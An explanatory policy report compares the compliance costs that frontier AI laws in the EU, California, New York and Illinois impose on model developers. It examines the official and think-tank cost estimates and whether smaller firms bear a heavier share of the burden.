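# What frontier AI rules cost developers, and whether smaller firms bear more of the burden

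## What do the laws require, and what counts as a compliance cost?

Frontier AI laws apply to companies that develop the largest artificial intelligence models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union adopted the first of these laws, the AI Act, in 2024. California followed with SB 53 in September 2025, and New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, which its legislature amended in 2026. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The laws require developers to document their models, assess them for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to a public authority.

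Complying with frontier AI rules takes staff, computing time and lawyers. People disagree about how much this costs and whether the burden is heavier for smaller developers, such as the French company Mistral, than for Google or OpenAI. They disagree partly because the published figures measure different things. One may cover the hours employees spend on forms, and another the price of a new security system. Few of the figures are based on what a frontier developer actually spent.

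### Training compute as a trigger

Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, through a long series of additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of those operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU's stricter duties start at 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, while California's and New York's start at 10^26, ten times higher. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach 10^25 in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. Frontier obligations are the legal duties that apply to models above these thresholds.

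Legislators worry about capability, which nobody can measure before a model exists, but training compute can be estimated in advance. A common approximation is six operations for each parameter and each token (word fragment) of training text, so a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer would know before buying any computing time that the model would exceed the European threshold but not the American one. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models, and a company that can pay for one can usually afford some compliance paperwork.

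The compute threshold is still a proxy, and as chips get cheaper and training methods more efficient, a fixed threshold gradually covers cheaper models. The EU therefore only presumes that a model above 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. A developer may contest this by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose such a risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission may also designate other models as posing a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold itself, according to a list of answers from the Commission. In the two American states, the count includes later modifications as well as the original training run, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an existing model.

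### The four laws

The AI Act has two tiers of duties. The lower tier covers every general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can perform many different tasks and that other firms can build into their products. Developers of systemic-risk models must meet the duties of both tiers. California and New York also classify developers by revenue, defining a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

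| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Dates and maximum penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any such model on the EU market | Technical documentation; information for firms building on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training content | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026. Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
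| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | All of the above, plus notifying the Commission, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Same dates and fines |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection. Large: published safety framework, risk-assessment summaries | In force since January 2026. Up to $1 million per violation |
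| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | Close to California's, but incident reports within 72 hours and no whistleblower rules. Large: ownership disclosure and a fee | From 1 January 2027. Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit duty falls on large frontier developers | Similar to California and New York, plus an annual independent audit | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits start in 2028 |

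The European duties vary widely in how much work they require. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to keep technical documentation up to date, give it to authorities on request, and summarize their training data using a template. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. The duties for models with systemic risk are more open-ended. The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* requires evaluations to use tools "reflecting the state of the art" and to include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Because the state of the art changes, a cost estimate from 2024 may cover a different amount of testing from what a developer must do in 2027.

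The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the power to fine did not start then, as the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules a year later, on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require corrective measures. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so some European compliance spending still lies ahead.

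The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before enforcement began. Its best-known change delays the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, until December 2027 or August 2028. The delay does not help companies in their role as model developers. The regulation leaves unchanged Articles 51 to 55, which define systemic-risk models and set the duties of model developers, and Article 101, which sets the fines. Savings attributed to the Omnibus may therefore go to other companies.

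The Omnibus did adjust the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that translates the model duties into concrete steps. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published by Lawfare, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. Those who follow neither the code nor a standard must show the Commission that they comply by some other adequate means. Under the Omnibus, the Commission publishes an assessment of the code's adequacy but can no longer approve a code by a binding act. The amended law also states that following the code creates no legal presumption of compliance. Signing is probably cheaper for most firms, because they start from an agreed list of measures instead of inventing their own, but it leaves some legal risk.

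California's and New York's laws overlap, so adding together the full cost of each would overstate the total. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* for the Future of Privacy Forum, found the required safety frameworks largely identical. These are public documents in which a large developer explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, secures unreleased models and decides whether to release them. Much of the similarity is recent. The 2026 amendment to the New York law replaced a compute-based definition of "large" with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company that has prepared for California has therefore already written most of what New York requires, though it needs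 a faster process for incidents.

Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. SB 315 is the first state law to do so, according to a July 2026 Morrison Foerster alert, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Because an outside auditor bills for the work, the cost of this duty is easier to measure than that of most others.

### Kinds of cost

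Economists divide compliance costs into administrative and substantive costs. Administrative costs come from producing information and filing it with a regulator, such as documentation, summaries and incident reports. Substantive costs come from changing what the firm does, for example by running more tests or strengthening security. A single duty can involve both. When a developer assesses whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, running the experiments is a substantive cost and writing them up is an administrative one, and the experiments may cost many times more.

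The American frameworks slightly blur the line between administrative and substantive costs. Writing a framework is an administrative task, but both states can penalise a large developer for breaking the one it publishes. Each promise therefore becomes a duty with its own cost, and the developer partly sets its substantive costs by what it promises. Gluck also points out that neither law explicitly mandates specific tests, which leaves open how much testing is enough.

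That gap is an example of legal uncertainty, which has its own costs. A firm that is unsure what the law requires may pay for more legal advice, run tests that no regulator wanted, or hold back a product in one market. New York's new oversight office can write further reporting rules, which would add to the RAISE Act's burden. Uncertainty usually shrinks as guidance and enforcement decisions accumulate, so an estimate from a law's first year may overstate the cost of uncertainty.

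Delay is a cost when compliance work holds up a launch. The firm permanently loses some revenue to competitors that launch first but receives the rest later, so counting all the postponed revenue as lost would overstate the cost. If the firm runs the evaluations alongside other launch preparations, there may be no delay.

Some regulators also charge fees. New York requires large frontier developers to pay a pro rata share of its oversight office's running costs, including indirect costs, whether or not they comply with the law. A European Parliament and Council regulation gives the EU's AI Office a new power to recover its supervision and enforcement costs from operators that do not comply. This power covers AI systems under the office's supervision, such as a chatbot from the same company that made the underlying model, and is separate from the duties that apply to models.

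Fines get the most attention, but they should be counted separately from compliance costs because a firm that complies pays none. The risk of a fine can still raise compliance spending. Suppose an extra €2 million of legal review lowers the chance of a €100 million fine by three percentage points. The review saves €3 million in fines on average, so a cautious firm will buy it. The €2 million is then a compliance cost, but adding the €100 million to the total would mix spending on compliance with penalties for breaking the law.

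The maximum fine depends on the jurisdiction and the firm. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the cap is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation. The €15 million cap applies to firms with turnover below €500 million, so a developer with €100 million in turnover could in theory lose 15% of it. Actual fines may be lower, because the article requires the Commission to weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, respect proportionality and take account of commitments under a code of practice.

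### The standard calculation

Governments mostly estimate administrative costs with one simple formula, often called the standard cost model:

annual cost = number of firms × (hours per task × hourly wage × times per year + yearly purchases)

A hypothetical law makes five developers file a risk summary every quarter. Each summary takes 60 hours of staff time at €90 an hour, and each firm pays an outside lawyer €10,000 a year to check its summaries. Each firm spends 60 × €90 × 4 = €21,600 a year on staff and €31,600 in total, so the five firms together spend €158,000 a year.

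The arithmetic is simple, and the disagreements are about the inputs. The statutes set some of the frequencies. In New York, a large developer must file its ownership disclosure every two years, review its framework at least once a year and submit a summary of any internal-use risk assessments every three months. Other frequencies depend on the business. A transparency report is due with each new or substantially modified model, so a company that releases six models a year must prepare six reports. Nobody knows in advance how many serious incidents a developer will have. The hours each task takes are even less certain, because an analyst has to ask firms, ask consultants or guess, and firms that dislike a law have a reason to overstate them.

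The invented figure also rests on the assumption that no firm would write such summaries without the law. If all five firms already write them for their own managers and the law adds only 20 hours to each summary, the staff cost falls to €7,200 per firm and the total, with the lawyers, to €86,000. This smaller number is the incremental cost, which is the spending that the law causes beyond what the firms would have spent anyway. The distinction matters a good deal for frontier obligations. New York, for instance, accepts a published model card as the transparency report if it contains the required items. Many developers already release this descriptive document with a new model, so the law may be responsible for very little of the cost of producing it.

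The formula includes substantive costs only if the analyst adds them. If the same law led each of the five firms to spend €2 million on tests it would otherwise have skipped, the total would rise from €86,000 to about €10.1 million. Two analysts could publish these different totals for the same law without either making an error.

A fixed cost does not grow with the size of the firm or the model. If every developer needs the same 20 extra hours and the same lawyer, each pays €17,200 a year. That is 0.17% of revenue for a firm that takes in €10 million, and less than 0.0002% for one that takes in €10 billion.

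## What have the European Union's official estimates covered?

The EU's official cost estimates for the AI Act assume that an AI system costs €170,000 to develop on average. Consultants made this assumption in 2021, when the European Commission was drafting its proposal. Many later figures come from their work, including a total of €31 billion that made headlines that year. Their calculations cover the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not the duties that now apply to developers of general-purpose models.

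### The cost of one AI system

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) used the standard cost model to estimate the cost of five requirements that the Commission had outlined in a 2020 policy paper. The team, from the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, listed the activities each requirement would involve and estimated how long each would take, using standard tables from Germany's Federal Statistical Office. They valued each hour at €32, a Eurostat figure for the information and communication sector.

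Staff time came to about 343 hours, or €10,977. A fifth of a full-time employee added €12,800, outside security testing added €5,000, and other purchases added €500. The total was €29,277 a year for one system, about 17% of its development cost.

No firm had complied with the law yet, so the team could not look at actual spending. They discussed their estimates with industry in workshops and sent out a questionnaire. At one workshop, most of the experts objected that €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, but the team kept that rate. Doubling the rate would raise the total to about €40,000. The team also left out the cost of outside lawyers and consultants, partly because it depends on a company's size and in-house expertise. This probably makes the estimate less reliable for small firms, which often have no legal department.

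The quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products, is a separate and much larger cost. Renda and colleagues estimated that creating one would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it another €71,400 a year. A company with several AI products could spread most of this cost across them. A company with only one would pay more to set up the procedures than to develop the €170,000 AI system.

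### What the Commission counted

The European Commission relied on the study for its 2021 impact assessment, which forecast the proposed law's costs and benefits. But the assessment's estimate of the cost per system was much lower than the study's, because the Commission counted only three of the five requirements in full.

| Requirement | Study's estimate | Commission's treatment |
|---|---|---|
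| Training data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 | Counted |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Left out, as a cost to the system's users |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out, except for firms that do not follow standard practice |
| Total | €29,277 | About €10,000, or €6,000–7,000 after allowing for existing work |

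The Commission reasoned that a supplier must make sure its product works with or without a law, so it mostly did not count robustness testing as an added cost. It also assumed that by 2025 firms would be doing about a third of the remaining work for their own reasons. It described the resulting €6,000 to €7,000 as 4–5% of development cost, although the exact range is 3.5% to 4.1%.

The allowance for existing work came from the supporting study, and there is little evidence for it. Renda and colleagues assumed that firms could avoid at most half of the compliance costs because they were already doing the work. They gave the IT sector the full 50% and other sectors less, depending on how intensively each used data. The average reduction was only 9%. The team then assumed that other sectors would gradually catch up with IT, which raised the reduction to 36% by 2025, so most of the allowance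 depends on how quickly they expected firms to learn.

The Commission left the cost of setting up a quality management system out of its totals. It assumed that companies whose products already undergo outside safety assessments had such a system. It assumed the same of companies selling facial recognition for public places, reasoning that customers would not risk their reputation on an unchecked product.

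The impact assessment also tested the effect on small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The European Commission accepted that small suppliers would in principle be affected more, since large companies can spread the cost of learning the rules over more applications and the cost of testing over more customers. It compared the €6,000 to €7,000 cost for one system with average annual value added. That cost would be almost 4% of the €174,000 average for an SME and about 0.01% of the €71.6 million average for a large enterprise.

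The Commission also argued that most of the fixed cost recurs with every new application, so a company with many applications gains little advantage. This is plausible for documentation, but much less so for a quality management system, which a company can use for all its products. The Commission had left out the cost of that system.

### From one system to the whole economy

To estimate a total for Europe, Renda and colleagues divided forecasts of AI investment by €170,000 to get a notional number of systems, then multiplied that number by €29,277. The forecasts for EU investment in 2025 ranged from €31.7 billion to €66.3 billion, so regulating every system would cost €5.5 billion to €11.4 billion that year. The allowance for existing work reduced this to between €3.5 billion and €7.3 billion. They also assumed that only 10% of systems would count as high-risk, which reduced the total to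 between €347 million and €726 million.

The Commission used its lower cost per system and assumed that 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk. It estimated costs of €100 million to €500 million a year by 2025, plus about €100 million for verification, mainly the fees of outside bodies that check a product's documentation. The high-risk share was a guess in both documents because legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses.

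Scaling costs with the value of AI gives strange results for individual companies. In *The AI Act*, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues applied the study's method to a model SME with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue. The estimate was almost €4 million and about 71 full-time employees, nearly half the workforce. When they instead priced the software and tasks such a firm would need, the estimate fell to €301,200 and fewer than three employees. The lower estimate also comes from a model, and the team called for empirical research to check it.

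This makes it risky to apply the 17% to anything much larger than the study's €170,000 system. For a developer that spends €100 million on a model, the compliance cost would be €29,277 if it is fixed and €17 million if it is proportional to spending. The study provides no basis for choosing between these figures, because its calculations didn't cover a system of that size.

### The dispute over €31 billion

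*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, July 2021) put the cost of the proposed law at €31 billion over five years. Mueller was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry American think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, also warned that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits.

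The €31 billion closely matches the supporting study's higher projections for 2021 to 2025, which add up to €31.3 billion if every AI system is regulated and no allowance is made for existing work. With the study's own allowance and its 10% high-risk share, the five-year cost is €2.4 billion, or €1.0 billion on the lower investment forecast.

*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), written by the same researchers as the study, objected to both omissions. It pointed out that the main duties applied only to high-risk systems, and that the 17% applied in full only to firms that did none of the required work already. The first objection matters far more, because counting only 10% of systems divides the total by ten, while allowing for existing work lowers the five-year total by less than a quarter.

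Mueller defended the estimate to Tech Monitor, a technology news site, arguing that the Commission's 10% was arbitrary and that the sectors with high-risk uses made up as much as 35% of the European economy. CEPS replied that the law covered specific uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not other educational software. Mueller had a point that the 10% had little basis. But even a 35% share would not justify the €31.3 billion estimate, because it would reduce the figure to about €11 billion.

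Mueller also asked why the law was needed if companies already made sure that their systems were accurate and robust. A Commission official answered that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. Both arguments are compatible with a low average cost, because a law can cost careful firms very little and still force careless ones to spend a good deal.

Another problem with the €31 billion estimate is that it covered 2021 to 2025, years in which the high-risk rules did not apply.

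The €400,000 figure has two competing explanations. CEPS suspected that Mueller had added €330,000 for setting up a quality management system to €71,400 for a year's maintenance, which comes to €401,400. The Commission official told Tech Monitor that the figure came from an expert whom the study quoted on medical device companies with 100 employees. Under either explanation, it is a maximum for a firm that starts with no quality management system.

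Commission staff considered that situation exceptional. They argued in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that including the cost would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had quality management in place. Mueller replied that this would favour established companies over new ones. This is the strongest part of Mueller's case, since a low average does not help a start-up that has to pay the full amount. A paper from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, later put the cost of a quality management system at "at least" €400,000 (2022), presenting Mueller's maximum as a minimum.

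In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson examined costs for individual organisations rather than the economy-wide total. They noted that the Commission had taken its figures from the supporting study but excluded some categories of cost, so readers needed to treat the two documents separately. They thought the Center for Data Innovation had missed this. CEPS similarly complained that Mueller credited the 17% to the Commission's impact assessment and cited page numbers that did not exist in it. The Commission's own figure was 4–5%.

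### Duties that came later

The argument was only about rules for AI applications. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) noted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's proposal did not class foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, as high-risk. They expected that amendments might add specific requirements for such models, and Parliament and the Council added them before adopting the Act in 2024.

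The 2021 estimates don't include the cost of tracking serious incidents involving a systemic-risk model, protecting the model from theft or summarising its training data for the public. The closest item to a frontier safety evaluation is €5,000 for security testing, which assumes about 30 hours of work by outside specialists. The Future Society, a non-profit, later used the 2021 figures in its own unofficial estimate for general-purpose models.

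The Commission returned to the Act's costs in November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus. By then the duties on general-purpose models had applied for three months. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accompanying the proposal still does not estimate what those duties cost developers.

Commission staff acknowledged in the document that evidence on compliance costs was limited because most of the Act did not apply yet, so they surveyed companies that had pledged to follow parts of it early. The survey ran for two weeks in September 2025 and drew 44 responses. Staff used the answers about costs to estimate savings on high-risk systems and staff training, but did not calculate a figure for model developers.

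The official estimates include the staff the AI Office would need for its new tasks, which is 53 full-time equivalents. Of these, 50 would enforce the rules for AI systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in large platforms. This staffing is a cost to the regulator and does not concern the duties on models.

### The savings in the Digital Omnibus

The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment for the Omnibus. In its proposal, it described the amendments as technical and meant to put already agreed rules into practice more efficiently, and argued that there were no policy options an impact assessment could meaningfully test and compare. Its staff instead estimated that five changes to the AI Act would together save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million a year.

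| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules until technical standards or similar guidance exist | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| End firms' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Simplify documentation for small mid-caps, firms somewhat larger than SMEs | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
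| Stop registering systems that are exempt from the high-risk rules | 1,485 firms × €100 | €0.15 million |
| Move supervision of some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |

Between half and three quarters of the total savings come from the staff-training duty. Parliament and the Council added that duty to the original Act, so the 2021 impact assessment did not cover it. In the survey, 36% of respondents expected it to cost them up to €10,000 a year. The European Commission used an average of €1,000, arguing that large companies were overrepresented among the respondents and that many firms would train their staff anyway. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither justifies €1,000 in particular. An average of €500 would reduce the savings by more than €110 million.

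The largest remaining item is based on the 2021 estimate of €100 million to €500 million for compliance, plus €100 million for verification. The Commission multiplied these amounts by 34%, the extra cost it expected if firms had to comply before technical standards were ready. That percentage also came from the survey, in which a fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, about 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and about 27% expected 20–50%. The rest could not give a figure.

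Using 80% for the top group and the midpoints of the other two ranges gives exactly 34%, but only if the 40% who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Among those who did answer, the average would be about 57%, which would raise the estimated saving to between €113 million and €340 million. But companies worried about the lack of standards may have been more likely to answer, and to give a high figure. The saving would also last only until the standards were available.

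The estimate for small mid-caps also reuses the 2021 figures, taking a quarter off the roughly €8,000 that the original assessment allowed for documentation and information. Its number of firms looks too high. Commission staff started with 38,000 small mid-caps and assumed that 41% use AI, a third of those also develop it, and a tenth of the developers fall under the requirements. Multiplying these gives about 520 firms, but the document uses 1,250. The difference is worth less than €1.5 million, so it barely affects the total.

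None of the five savings comes from a frontier obligation. The closest is the move to the AI Office, but that €3.7 million saving goes to national governments. A company that builds both a model and a chatbot may benefit from dealing with one regulator instead of 27, but the Commission did not estimate that benefit. The proposal also allowed developers of general-purpose models to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, which the 2024 Act had permitted only for high-risk systems. This could make some of their work easier, but the Commission did not estimate its value either.

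## What do United States federal and state estimates measure?

Most official US estimates for frontier AI laws measure what the laws would cost the government. Legislatures need these estimates, called fiscal analyses, because public agencies need money from the budget to take on new work. Anna Caballero, who chairs the California Senate's appropriations committee, said at a hearing that its members look at "what is it going to cost the state to implement", according to a transcript from the news organisation CalMatters.

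Fiscal analyses measure a law's effect on government budgets, so a frontier developer's spending to comply changes the estimate only if it affects tax revenue or gives an agency more work. The main official estimate of what frontier developers themselves would spend comes from a federal reporting rule that never took effect.

### What California expects to spend

California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Staff of an Assembly committee had called its requirements "not onerous" in an analysis that appears in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). They pointed out that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million in computing power to train, and that developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments.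 Both points are reasonable, but staff didn't estimate the cost of complying, which could be a few million dollars and still look small beside a $100 million training run.

For SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, Assembly staff listed the expected costs by agency. The amounts below come from the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which analyzes the bill as amended in September.

| Who pays | For what | Estimate |
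|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | Handling incident reports and risk summaries | Possibly low millions of dollars a year, plus set-up costs |
| Department of Technology | Advising on the law's definitions | Possibly hundreds of thousands a year |
| Department of Justice | Enforcement and a yearly report on whistleblowers | At least low hundreds of thousands if it hires staff |
| Government Operations Agency | Planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster | $2.5 million in total |
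| University of California | Running CalCompute, if it becomes the host | Unknown |
| Labor Commissioner | Enforcing whistleblower protections | Unknown |
| Courts | Hearing cases | Unknown, at about $1,000 per courtroom hour |

No line item covers a developer's costs. CalCompute, the only item with a precise total, is meant to give researchers access to computing power and is unrelated to regulating developers.

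The figures also depend on which version of the bill staff analyzed. In August, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) put the Justice Department's costs at $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Under that version, developers would have reported incidents to the Attorney General. Amendments on 5 September moved this work to the Office of Emergency Services, and Assembly staff lowered the estimate for the Justice Department. But the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) repeated the old $2 million figure while describing the amended bill. Adding that figure to the emergency office's costs would count the cost of handling incident reports twice.

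The September amendments made the law much cheaper for developers. Legislators dropped the annual independent audits planned from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. Dropping the audits saved the state very little, because developers would have paid the auditors and the state would only have received a short summary of each audit. The state's expected costs, if anything, went up, because two more agencies now had work to do. The state costs estimated in a fiscal analysis can therefore rise while developers' costs fall.

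### Who pays for the regulator

Most of California's costs fall on its General Fund, which taxpayers fund. An earlier version of SB 1047 would have let a new Frontier Model Division charge fees, but legislators removed the division and the fees before passing the bill.

New York instead funds its oversight office through a levy on large frontier developers. The Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, can collect unpaid levies and fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

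This levy is a direct cost of the law, and all of it is incremental, since no company would otherwise pay for a New York regulator. Its size depends on the office's budget and on how many developers share it. California's Justice Department expected eight staff and consultants to cost $2 million a year. If New York's office cost the same, five developers splitting the bill equally would each owe $400,000 a year, and ten would each owe $200,000. New York may divide the bill unequally, and an office with technical experts could cost much more.

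Such charges could become large under a ballot initiative proposed in California, which would create a state commission to certify frontier companies' plans for preventing harm. In some cases, the commission could delay new AI capabilities. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature on the budget, expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Companies would cover this through registration fees, penalties and annual assessments of up to 0.5% of their California revenue. A company earning $2 billion in the state could owe up to $10 million a year in assessments.

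The Legislative Analyst's Office considered companies' own compliance work only indirectly. It noted that firms might change their research or investment in California in response to the rules, which could affect their profits, their employment and therefore the taxes they pay. It called this effect uncertain and gave no amount.

### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

The federal government came closer to estimating private costs in September 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a reporting rule under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have applied to anyone in the United States training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that California and New York now use. It would also have applied to owners of very large computing clusters, even if they didn't train models.

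Each quarter, a company would have told the bureau about any such training run or cluster planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about how the company protected its training process, who owned the model's weights (its parameters), and the results of its safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. Companies with nothing new to report could have sent a simple notice.

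BIS estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds at the time. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours a year each, or 83 hours a quarter, which is roughly two weeks of one person's work. The bureau did not convert the hours into dollars.

The figure of 333 hours per company is a rough estimate. BIS gave a total of 5,000 hours without showing how many each task would take, and 15 companies was the top of its range. If only five had qualified, the same total would have meant 1,000 hours each. BIS may also have started from a round total instead of an estimate per company, because 5,000 doesn't divide evenly by 15.

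The bureau had some experience to draw on, having sent AI developers a mandatory survey on the same subjects in January 2024. Some companies had therefore already gathered much of the information and would only have had to update it.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, objected that the estimate "vastly underestimates the time and resource intensity involved". It cited "industry experience" but gave no estimate of its own. CCIA (2024) also asked for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and for 60 days to answer questions.

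CCIA is probably right that 333 hours was too low for a company's first year. Lawyers, security staff and researchers would all need to check an answer to the government about unreleased models, and two weeks of work a quarter leaves little time for each. CCIA's argument is weaker for later years, when a company would mostly be updating earlier answers. CCIA also had an interest in a high number. Companies that had answered the January survey could have reported how long it took.

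The US Chamber of Commerce and another trade group, TechNet, also called the total too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. The article also cites Peko Wan, chief executive of the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X, who told a trade publication that each company might pay $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At a lawyer's wage of about $100 an hour, that would cover 5,700 to 8,100 hours per company, more than BIS expected from all the companies combined. Pundi X does not train frontier models, so this figure deserves little weight.

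BIS also certified that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small businesses, so it did not have to analyse the effect on them in detail. It argued that only "well-resourced technology companies" could afford so much computing power. For this purpose, a small business was one with at most $47 million in annual revenue. The certification therefore does not cover a developer with, say, $200 million in revenue, which is small compared with Google but too large to meet this definition.

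President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025. In early 2026, a public tracker of federal rules still listed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal. No company ever filed under the rule, so nobody can compare the 5,000-hour estimate with actual experience.

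Even a correct total would have covered only part of what the state laws require. The rule required companies to report the results of any safety tests, but not to run tests or publish a safety framework. It is a reasonable benchmark only for the quarterly risk summaries that California and New York require.

### California's privacy rule

California estimates private costs when one of its agencies writes a major regulation. (The California Legislature's *SB 1123* (2026) proposed that agencies also count any offsetting savings.) SB 53 puts its duties directly into the statute, so this process did not cover developers' costs. It did cover new rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act, for which economists from a consulting firm and California State University prepared the assessment. AEI's estimates for frontier laws draw on that assessment.

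One of the privacy rules requires businesses to assess the risks of processing personal information. After talking to people in the industry, the economists estimated that this would take a business 120 hours in the first year. They priced each hour at $56.40, the simple average of the hourly wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61), which implies that each group does a third of the work. The first-year cost per business is therefore 120 × $56.40 = $6,768.

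The economists did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy act would have to do the assessments. They calculated the first-year cost if a quarter, half or all of them did, and averaged the results to get $207 million. They expected costs in later years to be 15% to 30% of that, or $31 million to $62 million. Rinehart objected to the averaging and preferred to count every business. Rinehart also noted that small firms may have to hire consultants, and at a market rate of $148 an hour the same 120 hours would cost $17,760.

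Rinehart values the official costs of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years, about nine times what these inputs support. A first year at $207 million and nine more at $31 million to $62 million each add up to $486 million to $765 million, and discounting future costs, as Rinehart does, can only reduce the total.

The privacy totals are also a poor guide to the cost of frontier laws. They are large because tens of thousands of businesses may have to comply, while the frontier laws apply to a handful of developers. Only the wages and the hours per firm are useful for estimating the cost of frontier laws, and the hours are for a different kind of assessment.

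### Chatbots as compliance officers

Rinehart had reason to distrust official estimates and wanted an alternative. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork and found that 76 gave no dollar cost. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Officials also doubted some of their own numbers.

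Rinehart asked three AI chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and estimate how many hours it would take to comply with each rule. The first-year estimates varied widely.

| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy: risk assessments | 120 hours | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California privacy: automated decisions | 240–360 hours | 80–300 | 450–730 |
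| Commerce Department reporting | 333 hours | 280 | Grok 380, Claude 1,140 |

Rinehart's March 2025 conclusion that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than the official sources fits Claude's and Grok's estimates for the privacy rules, but not all the other estimates. ChatGPT's estimates for automated decisions were mostly below the official range, and on the Commerce rule two of the three chatbots came within about 16% of the official figure. The pattern is clearer for later years, when officials expected the privacy risk assessments to take 18 to 36 hours a year and the chatbots gave between 40 and 240.

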